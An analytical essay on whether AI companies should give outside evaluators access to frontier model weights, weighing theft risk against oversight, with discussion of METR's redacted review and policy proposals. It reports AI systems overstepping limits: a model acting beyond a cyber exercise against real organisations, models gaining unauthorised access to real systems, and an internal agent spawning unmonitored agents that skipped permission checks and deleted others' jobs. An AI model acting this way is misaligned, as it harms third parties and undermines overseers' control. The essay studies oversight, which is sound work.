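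Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

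| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What readers of METR's text could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Its most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Redaction | Nothing important, apart from noted exceptions |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | The internal report itself |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Interviews, internal data and the private risk report | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence |

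Readers can examine part of the November argument for themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, progress on Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence in the same way. A second opinion would have been most useful on that evidence, because METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations and another team might have read it differently.

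The access still improved what the public knows, because it let an outsider read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and compare them. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version called it plausible that the overall effect did exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

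Lawmakers have not been able to check the redacted evidence either. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

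Interviews, headcounts and computing figures are not model weights, and Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions. Better weight security would therefore not have made the report more open.

### How government institutes get access

Government testers can more easily hold clearances, but the terms of their access are often less public than METR's. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that outsiders usually get non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

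A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary preview that gives the government access to the most capable models before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* criticises the order because the threshold for which models it covers is classified, so nobody outside can tell whether a particular model should have gone through the preview. In the European Union, by contrast, published law allows the AI Office to demand information, evaluate models, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

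More is publicly known about how the British institute uses its access. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on the incident in August, although the findings were awkward for both the developer and the institute, which had deliberately left internet access on.

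No evidence links that report to Anthropic's reported decision in September to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute. But a tester that depends on developers to grant access voluntarily has to wonder whether an unwelcome finding will affect its future access, and that worry can influence what it writes even if the developer never intends it to.

### Who gets in, and who can check the result

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

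METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it publicly contradicted the company on a sensitive question, which is some evidence that friendships do not determine its findings. The most serious problem seems to be that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whatever METR finds. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but an institute whose most important work needs a company's internal data depends on that company even if the company pays it nothing.

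Governments can also exclude people by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the company suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. As worded, the order would also have covered British government testers. It restricted use of the models, which is far less sensitive than access to their internals, so foreign researchers would be unlikely to get easier treatment inside a Weight Enclave.

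Critics of a company are more vulnerable than other researchers to unfair exclusion. The company can reject them, cite security and keep the details confidential, and outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound. Nobody publishes lists of rejected researchers, so it is unclear how often companies exclude critics this way.

Even if an evaluator is perfectly independent, other scientists cannot repeat the work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop out of opaque judgement. An accountant can check structured claims against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could verify. In such an immature field, researchers make progress by arguing over evidence, which they can't do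 if only six visitors have seen it.

### Ways to protect independence

Government clearance would address the main weakness of private vetting, because official investigators can draw on intelligence that companies never see. But a researcher can't apply for clearance on her own. RAND, in a report on how the US government vets personnel, explains that a federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for her official duties. An academic who wants to study a private company's model has no such duties unless an agency takes her on. The US also normally reserves clearances for its citizens. Requiring clearance would make it harder for a company to exclude its critics on security grounds, but it would give the government much of the control over who gets access, and the government may have its own interest in what the research finds.

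Companies use clean teams during mergers, in which a few people see the confidential material and pass on only their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement for audits. Part of the audit team would see the most sensitive information on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The other members could question the reasoning and write the report without seeing that information.

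Outsiders still can't repeat the work, but a second clean team from a different institution could. It would examine the same evidence independently and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. Because the evidence in METR's November assessment was ambiguous, agreement between two teams would have been much more persuasive than one team's conclusion. Giving more people access also gives spies more people to recruit, though this matters less when those people see interview notes and not weights.

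Disclosure rules work best if both sides agree on them before anyone knows the findings. METR's right to reveal that redactions occurred, and whether they mattered, is a good start because it discourages the company from redacting too much. The rules could also limit redactions to a fixed list of subjects and set a deadline for the company's review. Some redacted passages could become public after a year, when rivals will probably have caught up. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions, and sharing the full report with the board and, in some cases, regulators.

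The same principle could apply to results that leave an air-gapped network. Security staff would check them for hidden data and listed secrets, and someone outside the company would settle any dispute about whether a passage was secret. The company then could not block a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

A neutral body, rather than the developer, could choose the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper also calls for standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. If the body also assigned evaluators, a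 company could still refuse someone on security grounds, but it would have to justify the refusal to the body and accept a replacement it had not chosen. Bills in Congress that would place government evaluators inside companies would also take the choice away from the developer.

Cotra's objection also applies here, because a body that accredits auditors needs to know what a good audit looks like. It could start with simpler matters, such as conflicts of interest, secure data handling and honest reporting of redactions, while methods for judging the models mature. But an accrediting body could not overrule an order like the one of June 2026, so foreign researchers would still need their own government to negotiate access for them.

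## Does keeping outsiders away from the weights make the public safer?

Keeping every outsider away from the weights would spare a company the trouble of vetting, escorts and disclosure rules, and it would close some routes to theft. But then only the company's own staff could look inside the model for flaws. Which of these effects matters more to the public depends partly on how well the weights are already protected.

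### Which attackers can companies stop today?

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says the company's ASL-3 protections should stop most attackers other than states, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes from this claim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A visiting interpretability researcher allowed to work on those systems would arguably count as a sophisticated insider, as would many employees.

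The scope had not widened by August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report. Anthropic said it could not stop state attackers with new chains of exploits, and that no other frontier developer could either. It listed ten controls on the weights, including egress limits and approval by a second person, but redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six.

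Google DeepMind aims for what it calls Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and therefore needed stronger safeguards even during development. These include stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a company saves during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Such measures make theft harder, but listing them doesn't show which class of attacker they would stop.

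Outside assessments are no more reassuring. Rosen and Covino judge in *After Mythos*, a memo on US policy, that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. This is consistent with reported security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic has not reached SL4, though its policy includes that level in its recommendations for the industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

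The gap may also be hard to close. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The August report, as rud.is summarises it, still predicted that the task would get harder, because new computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security and each measure against distillation or fake accounts makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

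### How much do a few outsiders add?

Anthropic already gives many outsiders some access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors, vetted by outside vendors, generated roughly 133 million exchanges through the company's human feedback platforms in eleven months. These contractors could only query the models. Five supervised evaluators with the same access would add almost nothing to the risk of theft. The risk from researchers who work beside the weights should instead be compared with the risk from employees who do the same.

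Admitting outside researchers can add almost as much risk of theft at a company with weak security as at a secure one. Suppose a state has a 20% chance per year of stealing the weights through the company's staff and systems, and visiting researchers open a separate route with a 0.5% chance. The total rises to 20.4%, so weak security elsewhere offsets only a fifth of the risk the visitors add. At a much more secure company, where the state's chance was only 1%, the same visitors would raise the total to about 1.5%. That increase is much larger relative to the starting risk, but in absolute terms it is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 at the first company.

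The argument is stronger if attackers choose the easiest route, because a supervised visitor adds no risk until the company's own staff are harder to compromise than the visitor. Excluding outsiders therefore does the least good at today's companies and would do the most good at a company close to reaching SL5.

Security staff also have limited time. At a company below SL3, building an interface for outside researchers takes time away from fixing more serious weaknesses, unless the company's own researchers move to the same interface.

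### The case for putting security first

The main argument for excluding outsiders is that a company can run a missed test later, but it can't undo the theft of a model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary that calls for a "security-first approach", argues that theft does the most harm before a model is released. A rival who copies released models is always some months behind, while one who steals an internal model catches up at once. If that model can do AI research, the thief can use it to build the next one. An intruder could also sabotage a model that helps train others, passing a hidden flaw to its successors.

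But postponing a test is also risky, because the company may release the model or use it to train another before outsiders get access. The effects of a flaw the company missed can then be as hard to undo as a theft, particularly if the model has been writing the code meant to control it.

The harm from a theft also depends on how far behind the thief was. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, while Raschka, comparing public models, puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind. A stolen model would save a Chinese company roughly that much time. This could matter enormously if AI progress is fast or a war is near, but in calmer conditions the advantage would fade.

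Putting security first does not require keeping evaluators out, either. AI Frontiers calls for companies to disclose more about their internal models and for government evaluations to start earlier in development. It criticizes companies for spending too little on protection, and that criticism is compatible with giving some outsiders access.

### Three arguments for letting outsiders in

In *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, Stein-Perlman argues that limited access for a moderate number of researchers seems "very consistent with keeping control of the model". He suggests giving them access to fine-tuning, activations, output probabilities and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. More speculatively, he suggests that interpretability researchers could send code for the company to run. He accepts that companies should withhold any access that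 would effectively leak the weights.

Stein-Perlman's short post states its conclusion without testing it against particular attackers, and it gives no number for "moderate". At today's security levels, it is probably right about most of the access it lists, since a few megabytes of activations or a fine-tuning service reveal very little of the weights. At SL5, remote access to any of these would break the air gap, although sending code might still work. Stein-Perlman wants to speed up safety research in general and explicitly sets aside audits of a particular model. Researchers can do much of that general work on open-weight models, so they gain less from access to a closed model than an auditor would.

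The summary of the RUSI taskforce's report recommends, "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation", but the full text does not put evaluation first in every case. In it, Hurel and colleagues reject a "blanket restriction" and want protections matched to the risks of each evaluation. They also argue that poorly understood risks hurt both sides, because developers restrict access to be safe and evaluators then can't do their work properly.

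Google supported the project, and the report says its views are not necessarily Google's. A developer that wanted to keep evaluators out would be unlikely to fund this recommendation. Google's interests are more likely to affect the conditions of access. Hurel and colleagues propose non-compete clauses covering intellectual property, a security assessment of evaluators before they get access, and a duty to report dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. The security assessment is easy to justify. A broad non-compete clause would protect a developer's business at least as much as the public.

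The remaining argument is that a company can't secure its weights without outsiders. People who build a system tend to overlook its weaknesses, so there is good reason for the elite external attack teams that RAND prescribes from SL3 upwards. Some recent evidence supports this. According to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

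This shows that not every outsider makes the weights less safe, but it doesn't justify letting in an interpretability researcher, since attacking the defences is a different job from studying the model. The two jobs have begun to overlap, though, because a model can itself be a security threat. Anthropic now counts its own models hacking their way out of its systems among the risks it must defend against. A researcher who discovered that a model was planning to copy its weights elsewhere could prevent a theft.

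### Is security a pretext?

Companies have reasons unrelated to theft for keeping outsiders away. Stein-Perlman thinks they want to avoid headlines about researchers making a model do frightening things. He also mentions the suggestion that companies withhold access so that safety researchers will have to work for them, but he doubts this matters much. Competition is another motive, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

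A company can have all of these motives and also be sincerely worried about spies, so its behaviour is more informative than its statements.

| What to look at | If theft is the main worry | If publicity or competition is |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher offers to send code for staff to run | The company accepts, once staff have checked it | The company refuses this too |
| Contractors and business partners | They face the same limits for the same kind of access | They get in with less vetting than evaluators |
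| The company's own employees | They lose access they don't need | They keep it |
| A security problem that the company has fixed | Evaluators return | Evaluators stay out |
| Evaluators who have published awkward findings | They get the same terms as others | They lose access |

Some of Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the left-hand column. It reduced its own standing access to the weights. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them by the end of August under new rules. Evaluators must now use a sealed environment, let the model try to break out of it under supervision before testing, and monitor each run live. A company that wanted to end outside testing could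 have used those incidents as an excuse.

Anthropic also volunteered a good deal of embarrassing information in its August report. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, called some of it "rather alarming" in *Anthropic Risk Report* and noted that Anthropic did not have to disclose it. Still, a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out. The six redacted caveats could have been withheld for security or to protect the company's reputation, because a list of weaknesses in the defences would both help a thief and attract bad publicity.

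For eleven months, the contractors' conversations ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Although this was an oversight, a company that then cited security to refuse evaluators an unfiltered version would not be very believable. Security would be a more plausible reason to refuse them access to activations, which the contractors never had.

The most telling test of whether a company is using security as a pretext is how it responds when researchers offer to send code for it to run on the weights. This arrangement removes most of the risk of theft, but the findings could embarrass the company just as much. Outsiders can't yet apply the test because companies don't publish the requests they turn down. A public register of refused requests, with a reason for each, would make it much easier to check whether security is a pretext.

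### A rule for deciding

Access is worth granting if

added chance of theft × harm from theft < added chance of catching a serious flaw × harm averted

Whether keeping outsiders away makes the public safer depends on how much an outside researcher's visit raises the chance of theft and how much it raises the chance that somebody catches a flaw in time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, a 50% chance that the company would miss it, a 40% chance that the visitors would then find it, and a 50% chance that the company would act on the finding. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that outside access leads the company to act on a serious flaw it would have missed. If the company acted on only a tenth of such findings, that chance would fall to 0.4%.

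The table applies the rule to two cases. All the numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Model close to release, studied on site with a fixed tool | More capable internal model, studied by remote login |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of theft | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harm from theft | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 25 |
| Added chance of catching a serious flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Harm averted | 500 | 1,000 |
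| Expected benefit | 10 | 20 |
| Is access worth granting? | Yes | No |

The answer for the internal model depends on researchers logging in remotely. If they came to the site and used the fixed tool instead, the added chance of theft might fall to 0.1%, reducing the expected harm to 5. If the fixed tool also halved the chance of catching the flaw, because it allows less exploration, the expected benefit would be 10, and access would be worth granting after all. A company that doesn't consider how to admit researchers may refuse access when it should have changed the arrangement.

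The rule also has to cover all the visits together. Thirty projects that each add 0.1% to the chance of theft add about 3% in total, and the thirtieth team will probably find less than the first. But staff may take more care if they know that outsiders will check their work, even if the outsiders find no flaws.

Nobody has measured how much a research visit raises the chance of theft, or how much harm a stolen frontier model would do. Nor has anyone measured how often outsiders find serious flaws that a company would have missed, how often companies act on those findings, or how much harm the flaws would have done if nobody had caught them. Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps an auditor, but only for small automated auditors and fairly simple tasks.

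There is some evidence that companies miss problems. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that the biological filters were off, partly because the same setting had turned off the record of what they would have caught. It discovered its models' intrusions into real systems only after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. Reading activations would not have revealed either problem, but an outsider with access to logs and settings might have found them. These cases therefore support access to a company's records more than access to its weights.

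A company applying the rule may also reach a different answer than the public would. It bears much of the commercial loss from a theft and the embarrassment if outsiders find a flaw, while much of the harm from a dangerous flaw would fall on other people. This gives the company a reason to grant too little access. It has reasons to spend too little on security too. AI Frontiers argues that SL5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single company, and that some security work, such as fixing widely shared software, benefits competitors who pay nothing.

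### Models that never leave the company

The decision is hardest for models that a company doesn't plan to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or to train new ones at all. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

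Anthropic already has one such model, called Model 2, which it has no plans to release but which its staff use heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 is only about a month's progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability. But it scored 62.8% on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. That ability would be particularly useful to a thief who wants to build more models, and Mowshowitz objects that Model 2's weights have only ASL-3 protection.

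Keeping a model internal has security advantages. Customers can't distil it, and the company can run it without a public interface or even air-gap it, as described in the SL5 standard.

But internal models get the least outside scrutiny. A released model has millions of users, some of whom will publicly report misbehaviour. Most agreements with outside testers also focus on release. Rosen and Covino describe the testing of internal models as "voluntary and uneven", and say that the US government's agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. METR has examined internal models at four companies, but only because the companies agreed.

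Internal oversight can fail without anyone noticing. In a case from the August report, retold by rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them was monitored. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

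Outside access to internal models carries both a greater potential harm and a greater potential benefit. Theft would do more harm because the thief would gain abilities that nobody outside the company has, and an outside evaluator would be more likely to find something new because few people have examined these models. This favours letting a few outsiders work on site under strict limits over allowing either open access or none.

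### Rules that demand both

If companies have reasons to provide too little security and too little access, a law could require more of both. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to such a law. According to Hurel and colleagues, it promises independent evaluators access, including to the model's internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code also commits signatories to protecting unreleased weights with measures such as encryption, limits on unmonitored access and defences against insiders. The security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

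The code doesn't settle what happens when the two commitments conflict. It leaves the extent of access open, so a company that refuses to share activations can claim to be following the part on security. It is also doubtful how far the code applies to internal models, since the underlying AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market.

Rosen and Covino recommend a similar combination for the United States. The government would speed up technical standards for high-security data centres and run a small pilot to measure the cost of running models under advanced protection. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, would negotiate agreements to evaluate internal models, while a federal scheme would accredit independent evaluators and set standards for their access. They also propose a reserve of experts with security clearances whom the government could call on in a crisis.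 An academic who joined would have the official sponsor she otherwise lacks. But most of these measures rely on voluntary agreements, so a company could still decline.

Proposals in Congress in late 2026 would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. This suits a highly secure system better than remote testing because it needs no new connection to the outside and the government can vet the evaluators itself. The evaluators would also be there when a company starts using a model internally, so they wouldn't have to wait for a release.

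Resident evaluators would still be valuable targets for foreign intelligence services, more so than two-week visitors, because they would have lasting access to several models. Those who moved between companies could also carry know-how from one to another. If evaluators reported only to the government, other scientists would have no more evidence to examine than before. The law would need separate rules on what evaluators may publish and who decides when the company objects.
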